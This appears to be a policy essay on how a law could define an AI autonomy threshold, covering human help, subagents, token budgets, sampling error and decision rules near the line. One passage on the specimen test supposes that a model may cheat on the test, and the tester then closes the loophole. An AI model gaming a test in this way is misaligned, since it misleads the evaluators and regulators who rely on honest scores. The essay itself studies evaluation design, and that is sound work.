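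Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development is done at each level of Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. More than 90 percent of the work is at AL3 or above, and Claude has not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

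Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes that share of the work as "driven" by Claude and doesn't mention the supervisor. Work at AL4 is not necessarily unassisted, because a supervisor may only watch or may correct the agent every hour.

Claude could meet an autonomy threshold without doing AL5 work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would identify a problem, determine what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. In a test for an autonomy threshold, the tester states the task. A model could complete every task without help and still not reach AL5, because people had chosen the tasks.

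### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, also defines its levels by what people do. From the lowest level to the highest, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for support. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and carries out the work. The user can also be another AI system, and the next section covers that kind of help.

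The essay defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. It treats autonomy as separate from capability, so a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. Its autonomy levels are useful for describing a product, and the essay proposes that an independent body issue certificates based on them. They would make a poor legal threshold by themselves, because a developer could lower an agent's level by adding an approval button that a customer could write a script to press.

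A tester can check how much a person's approvals help the agent by replacing the person with a program that approves every request. If the agent succeeds just as often, the person was only giving permission. If it succeeds less often, the person had been catching its mistakes.

### Counting takeovers in self-driving cars

For years, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies that tested self-driving cars with a safety driver to count interventions, called disengagements, and report them annually. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or the driver had to take over for safety. Companies also reported the miles they had driven, so anyone could calculate the number of disengagements per mile.

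The disengagement rate is a poor basis for comparing companies. If one car has ten disengagements in 100,000 miles on quiet motorways and another has ten in 10,000 miles in a city centre, the first has a rate ten times lower but may drive worse. Companies also had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, and a cautious human driver would take over more often. A company that wanted a good rate had reason to choose easy roads and discourage early takeovers, which could make the tests more dangerous. In 2025 the department proposed replacing the annual disengagement reports with reports of system failures.

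Tests of AI agents can avoid part of this problem because a regulator can give every model the same tasks, but someone must still judge when to step in. A rule could allow help that supplies an ability the agent lacks only after the agent has made no progress for a stated time, and score the attempt as a failure from that point on. The rest of the run would still show what the agent can do with help.

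### Choosing a rule for human help

The most suitable rule for a general autonomy threshold allows only answers the tester wrote beforehand and interventions that restore the test. The log should give the time, exact wording and reason for each intervention. Someone who doesn't know whether the attempt succeeded should classify the interventions, since a tester who has seen a good result may be tempted to call a hint a clarification. If a classification is doubtful and would change the verdict, the tester can repeat the attempt without that help.

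A law against misuse needs a different rule, because the misuser can help the AI. The test should allow any help the misuser could give, but no expertise that person lacks. If the misuser is a novice, testers could open accounts, press buttons and restart stalled runs, but could not explain to the AI why an attack failed.

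## Parallel instances, subagents and orchestration

An agent can also get help from other AI systems, including other instances of the same model. Rules on human help don't cover this, yet it can change the verdict on a model. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared software that agents built to serve a large language model to users with software from human engineers. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum reasoning effort beat the human version, and Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort did not. When both models were required to use subagents at the same effort settings, Opus 5.5 beat the human version and GPT-6.1 Sol fell far below it.

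### Four ways to combine instances

Orchestration means deciding which instance does what and passing results between them. A program, a model or a person can do it.

| Arrangement | What it can add | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent copies try the same task | More tries | Repeated work, and the need for a way to pick the right result |
| One instance directs subagents | Division of work, a fresh context for each part, review | Unclear instructions, gaps and duplicated work |
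| Peers exchange messages | Shared findings, correction of each other's mistakes | Many messages to read, and conflicts over the same work |
| Different models work together | Abilities that one of the models lacks | Doubt about which model's ability the score measures |

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which one instance, the lead agent, directs subagents. The lead agent plans the research and saves the plan, because the system truncates its context at 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, which search separately and return condensed findings. The lead agent then decides whether to start more. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated supply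 chains in 2025.

Peers can also get in each other's way. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites an experiment by Carlini in which sixteen parallel agents shared a task list, with locks to stop two from taking the same item. They still collided when they all ran into the same bug. The paper also cites an Anthropic team of agents that had only messaging tools and worked on proofs in Lean, where a dozen helpers became sub-leads between the lead and the rest. A law that treated peers and subagents differently would therefore have to classify what the agents did, since a team can change its structure during a run.

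When a system combines different models, the stronger one may do the part of the task that most affects the result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company on web research. A weak Claude model directing strong ones scored 42 percent, while a team of only strong Claude models scored 32 percent. For OpenAI and Google models, mixed teams with a lead did worse than all-strong teams. In all three families, strong subagents helped more than a strong lead, so if a report names only the lead, readers could credit a weak model with a strong model's work.

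### Divisible and sequential tasks

In Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 directing Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead Opus 4 agent could divide the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed. This is a relative gain on a private test, so it doesn't show whether either system would exceed a particular threshold.

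The team also used much more computation. Anthropic estimates that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the team would have used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance.

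Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The table gives average scores across eight or nine models, with an illustrative 50 percent threshold.

| Benchmark | One instance | Lead with subagents | Best kind of team | Effect of a lead with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% | Moves above |
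| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% | Moves below |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% | Stays above |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% | Stays below |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% | Stays above |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% | Stays below |

The relative gain on Finance Agent was 80.8 percent. Three subagents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time, and the lead agent then combined their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before, and all four kinds of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. The single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object, while a team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see.

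Independent copies produced the worst results on PlanCraft, but this setup was a weak version of repeated attempts. A program joined the copies' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so nothing filtered out the errors.

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent scored above about 45 percent. Workbench is an exception, and the pattern became less certain after they accounted for having only six benchmarks. If the pattern holds, using multiple agents will matter less on existing tests as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 fits this pattern, as its system card lists BrowseComp scores of 83.73 percent for the best single-agent configuration and 86.57 percent for a multi-agent one. The 90.2 percent gain came from a different test, so these scores do not show that the gain has shrunk.

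Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence on current models, although they ran each condition only once. They gave each agent 12 hours and four graphics processors (GPUs), and scored the finished software by the simulated income per GPU-hour from the requests it served. The human-built software earned $8.18 per GPU-hour.

| Model | Alone | With required subagents | Cost alone | Cost with subagents |
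|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | $7.31 | $10.32 | $55.83 | $101.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | $9.70 | $2.09 | $42.78 | $69.86 |

When the researchers merely allowed subagents, neither model started any. They then required at least five subagent tasks and left the division of work to the model. Opus 5.5 started six subagents and gave those working on low-level code and speed tests a GPU each, so they could test their own work. GPT-6.1 Sol started 18, kept the GPUs for itself and assigned its subagents small changes to the starting software. Working alone, it had replaced that software within an hour. About 28 percent of its tool calls went to coordination, and it completed 8 full tests instead of 21.

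### Equal tokens

The gain for Opus 5.5 does not clearly hold at equal cost. A single Opus 5.5 agent at medium effort earned $11.07 and cost $90.77, so it did slightly better than the team for less money. The single run at high effort was an easy baseline to beat because it ended after only 7.2 of its 12 hours.

A theoretical argument suggests why one agent may do as well as a team with the same budget. In Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), *Y* is the correct answer, *C* is everything a single agent has in its record, and *M* is the set of messages that agents in a team pass on. If the messages are derived from *C*, they cannot contain more information about the answer:

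*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The argument assumes that the single agent uses its whole record perfectly. Real models overlook facts in long or cluttered records, and a team that divides up the material may then do better. The inequality also does not cover subagents that use tools to find facts the single agent never had.

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require combining several facts, giving single agents and teams the same limit on reasoning tokens. The single agent generally matched or beat five kinds of team, except at a limit of 100 tokens, which was too low for useful reasoning. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 500 tokens, a team scored 66 percent on one benchmark and the single agent scored 60 percent. But Gemini's visible reasoning in a single call tended to stop well short of the limit, while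 teams produced more because they made several calls. A tester should therefore compare the tokens each system used as well as the tokens it was allowed.

Many earlier studies compared teams of agents with a single answer from one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared or reversed once the single model could also produce several answers. In an experiment by Choi and co-workers that illustrates this effect, one answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark. Five agents that debated for two rounds reached 71.5 percent, but a majority vote on their answers from before the debate reached 74.7 percent.

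Reading messages uses tokens too. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate costs as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

single answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one prompt and answer. With *r* at one half, a two-round debate costs as much as 20 single answers for five agents and 230 for twenty. Agents that report only to a lead avoid most of this growth.

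Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a rule for unequal budgets. A tester can show that teamwork helps only if the baseline has at least as many resources as the team, but can rule out a gain using a baseline with fewer resources if it scores as high. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) makes the second kind of comparison. A planner, an executor and a critic, all running on one small model, completed 76.9 percent of 134 household tasks in a text game. A single agent completed 75.4 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the team made 1.8 times as many model calls.

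Some gains seem to remain when token budgets are matched. Developers trained the model Avalon-M1 to act as a chief executive that hires up to eight specialists and writes their roles. *s³* (2026) notes that a single agent with the same number of tokens recovered about three fifths of Avalon-M1's gain. The rest could come from teamwork or from the training, because the developers did not train a single agent on the same tasks. Kim and colleagues describe their token budgets as matched, which would make the Finance Agent gain strong evidence for teamwork. However, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes that study as only approximately matched, by maximum number of iterations.

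### The Bun port

In real projects, it can be hard to tell what a test measures. In 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, his program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days. Sumner found the first arrangement too slow and split the work into four parts, each with 16 instances of Claude, so up to 64 worked at once. Before each commit (a saved set of changes), instances told to look for faults reviewed the work twice. None of the code compiled at first, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing roughly 1,600 errors.

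The project took 11 days. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as writing that he monitored the workflows for most of that time, read outputs by hand and prompted Claude "to edit the loop to fix things". The project also had a test suite with a million assertions. The tests did not depend on the programming language, so they could be used to check the Rust version.

"Claude ported Bun" could therefore describe the model alone, the model in this arrangement, or the arrangement supervised by an expert. The human contribution is also uncertain, since Anthropic's page for a developer event credits Sumner's "team". The port is good evidence that the full combination can translate a very large program, but weak evidence that Claude would have done so without Sumner, who noticed problems and had the loop changed. Those changes were corrections under the previous section's rules, so the port was not unassisted.

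A regulator could separate these contributions by repeating the port, first with the final workflow but no supervisor, then with a plain instruction to translate the program. Success with the plain instruction would be much stronger evidence about the model. The existing tests would still make this task easier than writing new software, because agents could check their work at every stage.

### Counting rules

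A hypothetical example shows how the rules differ. In each of 100 tasks, a model must find which of 400 contracts contain a forbidden clause. The threshold is 50 percent, and the reference budget is 20 million tokens per task. A single instance working alone loses track of its findings as its record grows. In the team version, the tester's program gives 20 subagents 20 contracts each, and a lead agent combines the results.

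| Set-up | Total tokens per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 20 million | 30% |
| One instance | 60 million | 42% |
| One instance that may start subagents but starts none | 20 million | 30% |
| Lead with 20 subagents | 20 million | 55% |
| Lead with 20 subagents | 60 million | 70% |

If the test allows only a single instance, the model stays below the threshold, even with three times the reference budget. Such a test is easy to repeat but needs a definition of an instance. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's concept of a thread could serve as one. A thread is a series of calls in which each call reads only the task and that series' own earlier outputs. By this definition, a scaffold that summarises its record and continues is still one instance, but adding a separate reviewer makes two. The planner and reviewer in the GAIA study would break the single-instance rule. The rule also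 leaves out what customers can do, since Claude Code and Codex both include tools for starting subagents.

If the definition allows any number of instances within one total budget, the model crosses the threshold with 55 percent. The 70 percent doesn't count, because it took three times the budget. The total has to include every subagent's tokens, even those spent on reading messages and on work the lead agent discards. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, while total use kept rising as the team grew. A limit per agent would therefore have missed the rise in total use.

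Equal token totals do not control for speed. Anthropic reports that working in parallel cut the time for complex research by up to 90 percent. If the harm depends on speed, the law should also limit elapsed time and state how many instances may run at once. With only a time limit, twenty instances could do about twenty times as much work as one.

*Subagents count only if the model starts them itself.* Under this rule, the model stays below the threshold, because the tester's program divided the contracts and the model started no subagents when it had the choice. The rule tests whether a model can organise work, which matters for a system acting with no human accomplice. But the result may depend on the prompt. In the Singularity-Bench test, both models started subagents only after the researchers added a prompt section requiring them to do so. The rule should allow a general instruction to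 delegate, written before the test, and forbid a ready-made division of the task.

Helper models should be named and tested alone. Suppose another company's contract-reading model replaces the 20 subagents and the team scores 75 percent. If the helper scores 65 percent alone, the team's result is little evidence about the lead agent. If it scores 35 percent, it would have failed by itself, so the lead agent or the division of the work must have contributed. The helper must have the same total budget as the team when tested alone, because otherwise a low score may only reflect a shortage of tokens. The same rule should apply when another model answers the agent's questions or corrects its work, since a stronger model can supply the same expertise as a human supervisor.

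### Who or what passed

The model fails the contract test as a single instance and passes with 20 subagents on the same total budget. There is a good case for attributing the pass to the model, because its weights produced every judgement about the contracts. The orchestration only split a list, which takes a few lines of code. Developers can also train a model to delegate, as they did with Avalon-M1, and the skill is then in the weights. An exemption based on the single-instance score would cover a model that any competent customer could raise above the threshold.

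There is a stronger case for crediting the result to the orchestration software when the software contains knowledge of the task. A programmer who worked out the steps of a network attack and assigned one to each subagent would have done the planning. A tester can check this by running other models in the same program. Suppose a weaker model completes 10 percent of the contract tasks alone and 20 percent with the program. The program then adds 10 percentage points for the weaker model and 25 for the stronger one, so no single number measures its contribution. The program would also be hard to restrict, because anyone could rewrite it.

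Attributing the result to the deployed system fits how harm occurs, because an operator chooses the number of instances, the budget, the tools and the supervision, and can change all of them. A regulator could allow the model's use as a single assistant and require a licence to run it in teams. This approach works only while somebody controls access to the model. Once the weights are public, the regulator would have to find every operator, and customers could build thousands of different systems from one model.

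For a decision about releasing a model, the pass should count against the model if general orchestration that users can easily obtain is enough to produce it. If the pass requires a specialised program, the operator who combines that program with the model should bear the restriction, and the regulator should test the combination as the operator runs it. The developer should not be restricted merely because such a program exists. A developer that supplies both the model and the program is responsible for the result under either approach.

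## A complete definition, and decisions near the line

A definition of autonomy has to set all the test conditions together, because a generous rule on one can cancel a strict rule on another. The sample definition below does this in two versions. The *obtainable version* covers a model if somebody could get it to do the work, and suits a law against misuse. The *dependable version* covers a model that does the work nearly every time. It suits a licence for unsupervised use, so developers would want their models to meet it.

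### A specimen in two versions

Both versions use 200 tasks that developers have not seen, each taking a skilled person about eight hours. A model crosses the line if its average score exceeds 50 percent. The numbers are illustrative.

| Condition | Obtainable version | Dependable version |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release version or reduced-refusal version, whichever scores higher | Release version, with the safeguards customers get |
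| Scaffold | The best of the reference scaffold, any that the developer advertises, and any that two engineers find in 20 working days | The regulator's dated reference scaffold |
| Tools | Command line, files, browser, search over stored pages, simulated accounts, and anything a customer could connect in a day for €500 | Command line, files, browser, search over stored pages, simulated accounts, and tools sold with the model |
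| Inference budget | $1,000 per task, at a dated price list, divided among attempts as the tester chooses | $100 per attempt, at the same prices |
| Attempts | One success within the budget is enough (pass@10 if each attempt gets $100) | All of five attempts must succeed (pass^5) |
| Success criterion | The work meets every stated requirement, on tasks where a user can recognise success and failures are cheap | The work meets every stated requirement and causes no unintended changes |
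| Permitted training | Up to $10,000 of training on similar work in a different environment, if users can train the model | None |
| Human help | Answers written beforehand, repairs that restore the test, and routine help that needs no expertise | Answers written beforehand and repairs that restore the test |
| Instances | Any number within the budget | One, plus any that the model starts itself, within the budget |

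If a fault outside the model ends an attempt, the tester repeats the attempt. If the model cheats, the tester closes the loophole before repeating it. To estimate the scores, the tester spends up to $2,000 per task, which pays for 20 attempts at $100 each. Model use for the whole test therefore costs at most $400,000, which a company with $500 million in revenue can afford but a small developer probably can't.

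Two versions are necessary because a model can improve at one without improving much at the other. In comments on a draft government guide to testing, researchers at Princeton University argued that evaluators should treat reliability and accuracy as separate objectives. They based this argument on over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, and called their findings preliminary.

### Three models

Heron, Kestrel and Wren are invented models. The developers of Heron and Kestrel keep the weights private and do not sell fine-tuning. Wren's developer has published the model's weights.

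- Heron completes some tasks every time and never completes the rest. With the reference scaffold, it completes 44 percent of the tasks as a single instance and 57 percent when it may start subagents. With the engineers' best scaffold and subagents, it completes 59 percent.
- Kestrel has a 20 percent chance of completing any task in a $100 attempt, with either scaffold. In a $1,000 attempt, the chance is 60 percent.
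- Wren has a 3 percent chance of completing any task in a $100 attempt. After the permitted training, the chance is 10 percent.

| Model | Obtainable version | Dependable version | A change that would reverse a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 59%, over | 57%, over | Allowing only one instance: 44% in the dependable version |
| Kestrel | 89%, over | 0.03%, below | A budget of $100 per task: 20% in the obtainable version |
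| Wren | 65%, over | Practically 0%, below | No further training: 26% in the obtainable version |

The obtainable version covers all three models, and the dependable version covers only Heron. A legislator who thinks Wren is too weak to restrict could halve the obtainable budget to $500. With five attempts, Wren would score 41 percent and be exempt, while Kestrel would score 67 percent and still be covered.

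### When one condition replaces another

A larger budget can make up for fewer attempts. Suppose a drafter worries that ten attempts are too many and allows only one, but sets no budget. The tester could then give Kestrel a single $1,000 attempt, and it would cross the line with 60 percent. The specimen definition prevents this by limiting the total budget for each task.

Subagents can replace an elaborate scaffold. The engineers' best scaffold for Heron calls the model separately to plan the work and to review it. With the plain reference scaffold, Heron starts one subagent to plan and another to review, which is nearly the same arrangement. Heron completes 56 percent of the tasks as a single instance in the engineers' scaffold, and 57 percent with subagents in the reference scaffold. Using both the engineers' scaffold and subagents adds only a little more. A law that prescribes a plain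 scaffold to exclude elaborate engineering can therefore still allow much of it by permitting subagents.

More attempts can also substitute for training. Without training, Wren would cross the line with 23 attempts instead of ten. Milletarì and Kundu found a similar effect in real data on Qwen3.8-27B. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on the Thinkingbox tasks, but on pass@5 the difference from the untrained version could have been due to chance, and on pass@20 it almost disappeared. Under a law that counted one success in twenty attempts, the two versions would get nearly the same result.

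Testers often check a verdict by changing one condition at a time, which can miss combinations of changes that reverse it. In the dependable version, raising Kestrel's budget to $1,000 per attempt gives a score of 8 percent. Counting average success instead of five successes in a row gives 20 percent. Making both changes gives 60 percent and reverses the verdict. Before a definition becomes law, its drafters should test pairs of conditions, starting with budget and attempts, scaffold and instances, and training and attempts.

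### Sampling error

A model that completes 20 of 40 tasks, with one attempt at each, scores 50 percent with a standard error of about 8 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 0.079). The standard error measures how far such a score typically falls from the model's true average. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 65 percent, so this test can't show whether the model's true average is above or below a 50 percent line.

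Some of the error comes from luck within each attempt, and some comes from which tasks the test happened to include. Milletarì and Kundu's framework, dated November 2026, separates the two. Suppose a tester draws *M* tasks at random from a larger population and makes *N* attempts at each. The variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, is

(τ² + *q*/*N*) / *M*,

where τ² measures how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks, and *q* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over tasks on which the chance is *p*. More attempts reduce only the part that contains *q*, while more tasks reduce both parts.

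The table applies the formula to 40 tasks and an average score of 50 percent. It gives the standard error in percentage points.

| Attempts per task | Same 50% chance on every task | Chances spread evenly from 0 to 100% | Half always completed, half never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 7.9 |

For a model like Heron, extra attempts at the same tasks do not reduce the standard error. With 400 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error would be 2.5 points in all three cases. It is therefore better to use a fixed number of attempts on new tasks than on repeats, although someone has to write the new tasks, and pass@k and pass^k still need repeated attempts.

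Testers who overlook this can be far too confident. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and got an average of 48 percent. The correct standard error is 7.3 points, but treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks would give 2.5. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent random draws. If a regulator picks the tasks by hand, or many of them resemble each other, the true uncertainty may be larger, and more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative selection.

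A legislature can choose whether the selection of tasks counts as a source of error. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the benchmark questions without differing significantly on the wider population. If a law defines autonomy as completing half of a fixed list of tasks, the only error comes from chance variation between attempts at those tasks. But the tasks on a fixed list eventually leak, and the public also cares about work that isn't on the list, so the law should refer to the wider population and accept the larger error.

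Scores can differ from one run to the next, even on the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using three models, two scaffolds and two randomness settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

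One of the models, Qwen3-32B, averaged 23.9 percent in one scaffold, but individual runs ranged from 21.4 to 26.4 percent. If the legal threshold were 24 percent, a developer that reported one run could be exempt or covered by chance, and one that made ten runs could report only the lowest. A law should therefore set the number of runs in advance and count all of them.

Always choosing the most likely token did not remove the variation, because the software and hardware that run a model introduce small numerical differences. In one task, two runs were identical for 93 tokens and then worded the next step differently. One run searched a single file and later inserted its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded. Always choosing the most likely token also lowered the score of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31 to 20 percent in one scaffold. This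 is another reason for a definition to require the setting customers normally use.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about nine runs of each system for a good chance of detecting a difference of 2 points, and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point. The variation between their runs does not include the error from choosing tasks, because every run used the same 500. The third model, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5 percent in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. If the 500 tasks were a random sample of software repairs, the standard error of one run as an estimate for software repairs in general would be about twice that standard deviation.

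### Rules for a score near the line

A model with a true score of 54 percent would fail to exceed a 50 percent threshold in more than a third of tests that gave it one attempt at each of 40 tasks. With 200 tasks, it would fail in about one in seven tests. Extra tasks do not help if the model's true score is exactly at the threshold. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a study of manufacturing, proves that the chance of approval approaches 50 percent when the true value equals the limit.

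A definition therefore needs a decision rule that specifies how to treat uncertainty. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), an international guide for testing laboratories, calls for the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before any measurements. The table compares four rules for the obtainable version, where crossing the line brings restrictions. It uses one-sided 95 percent bounds and assumes a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, which is about the maximum for 200 randomly chosen tasks and occurs when the score is near 50 percent.

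| Rule | Score of 45% | Score of 54% | Who bears the burden of proof | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate: the score itself must exceed 50% | Exempt | Restricted | Neither side | Neither |
| Upper bound must exceed 50% | Restricted (51%) | Restricted (60%) | The developer, who must show that the model is below the line | False catches |
| Lower bound must exceed 50% | Exempt (39%) | Exempt (48%) | The regulator, who must show that it is over | False passes |
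| Score plus a 10-point margin must exceed 50% | Restricted (55%) | Restricted (64%) | The developer | False catches, if elicitation was good |

A guide by JCGM (2012), an international committee on measurement, calls the point-estimate rule "shared risk", because both sides bear the consequences of wrong decisions. It uses speeding fines to illustrate a rule like the lower bound. If the limit is 100 km/h and a radar's standard uncertainty is 2 percent, police who want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only if the reading is about 107 km/h or higher.

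The opposite caution makes sense when a wrong approval has serious consequences. In another JCGM example, 10 percent of the resistors a factory makes are out of tolerance. The factory sets its acceptance limits slightly inside the tolerance limits. In a batch of 100, it then ships only one bad resistor but rejects seven good ones.

The upper bound is better for a law against serious misuse, particularly before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can reverse a false pass once the weights are public. The lower bound suits penalties and the dependable version, where a developer gets a licence if its model crosses the line. Heron's 57 percent has a lower bound of about 51, so it would barely qualify. Although the misuse and dependable versions use opposite bounds, the developer bears the burden of proof in both because it is asking for permission.

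When crossing the line brings restrictions, using the lower bound favors developers who run small tests. A model that completes 24 of 40 tasks scores 60 percent, but its lower bound of 47 percent is below the line, so it stays exempt. Under the upper bound, a developer whose model is well below the line has reason to pay for more tasks. The law should set a minimum number of tasks under either rule.

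A model that fails every attempt at a task in testing may still be able to do it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model which gives a harmful answer once in a thousand requests has a 73 percent chance of giving none in a test of 313. The same reasoning applies to a short list of dangerous tasks where one success counts. If a model fails all 20 attempts at such a task, its true chance of success per attempt could still be almost 14 percent, which would make its pass@10 about 78 percent. A developer would need 44 failures in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that pass@10 on that task is below 50 percent.

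Confidence bounds also do not account for under-elicitation. If the scaffold is poor, running thousands of tasks gives a very precise estimate of a score that is too low. METR therefore suggested adding a safety margin for improvements that the developer or outsiders, including people who steal the weights, might make after the test. In its template for company policies, METR (2025) asks for "appropriate safety margins", but a law needs to state the margin as a number.

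The 10-point margin in the table is arbitrary, and the measured gaps between scaffolds range from almost nothing to nearly 30 points. A regulator could base the margin on experience by retesting models a year later with the best methods then available. If 20 models had gained 6 points on average and 14 at most, a margin of 14 would have covered all of them. A fixed margin has precedent. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency adds the same margin to its limits for every laboratory, whatever that laboratory's own uncertainty.

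Not every model needs the full test. *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of the EU's Code of Practice, lets developers use less advanced methods if these can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre similarly recommends reserving costlier evaluations for some models. If a model completes only 4 of 40 tasks in the obtainable version, the upper bound on its success rate is about 21 percent, and the tester could stop unless a better scaffold could plausibly add 30 points.

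A law can include intermediate verdicts between pass and fail. ILAC describes a scheme with four results: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. After a conditional result, the law could require a second test on new tasks and forbid the developer from publishing the weights until that test is complete. This would delay some harmless models, but a developer whose model scores 49 percent would no longer escape every duty that applies at 51 percent.

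### Keeping the configuration current

In *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because without it a law may stop covering the systems it was meant for. They note that the final draft of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, provided for no updates except an adjustment for inflation.

The regulator should publish dated versions of the reference configuration. The 2027 version, for example, would include the scaffold, tool list, price list and task-writing rules, and the regulator would state in each verdict which version it used. Scheduling a review every year gives developers time to plan. The regulator should also be able to start a review early, for instance if somebody publishes a scaffold that raises several models' scores by more than 10 points.

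Before a new version replaces the old one, the tester should run the same models in both. In this invented example, a company releases a model in 2027 and its successor in 2028:

| Model | 2027 configuration | 2028 configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2027 | 44% | 53% |
| Released in 2028 | 51% | 60% |

The company's official score rose 16 points, from 44 percent in 2027 to 60 percent in 2028. The table shows that only 7 of those points came from the new model and 9 came from the new test, so comparing the official scores alone would overstate the models' improvement. If the scaffold and the tasks changed together, the tester should also run the new scaffold on the old tasks. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the 9 points came from better elicitation or easier tasks.

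The 2027 model crosses the line under the new configuration although its weights have not changed. A public record should list every changed verdict with its cause: a change in the model, a change in the test, or a correction of an earlier mistake. If many verdicts changed because of the test, that would suggest that the old configuration understated what models could do, or that the new one is too generous.

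The law must also specify what happens to the older model. If the new scaffold is publicly available, users can do more with the model than they could in 2027, so a law against misuse should cover it after a notice period. If only the tasks became easier, the old verdict should stand. If the weights are already public, a new verdict can restrict only companies that offer the model as a service, which is another reason to use a margin in the original test.

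### Statute, agency or standards body

Numbers in a statute are public, developers can plan for them, and a regulated company would find them hard to weaken quietly. But if a statute had fixed a budget of 2.5 million tokens, only the legislature could raise it, and UK AISI's results show how much capability a test with such a limit can miss.

An agency can revise the configuration every year and employ people who understand it. NIST already does related work. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to testing language models and agents. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see. But the guide is voluntary, and an agency that lacks staff may adopt whatever companies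 propose.

Delegation also transfers more power than it may appear to. If a model has the same chance of success on every task and scores 45 percent on pass@10, an agency could raise its score to 70 percent by allowing twenty attempts instead of ten. That would put the model over a legal line of 50 percent without changing the line. Arnold and Bernardo would limit this discretion with a purpose clause, which states what the law is meant to cover and how far updates may extend it. They also recommend regular reviews, a competent body with enough resources, and public notice.

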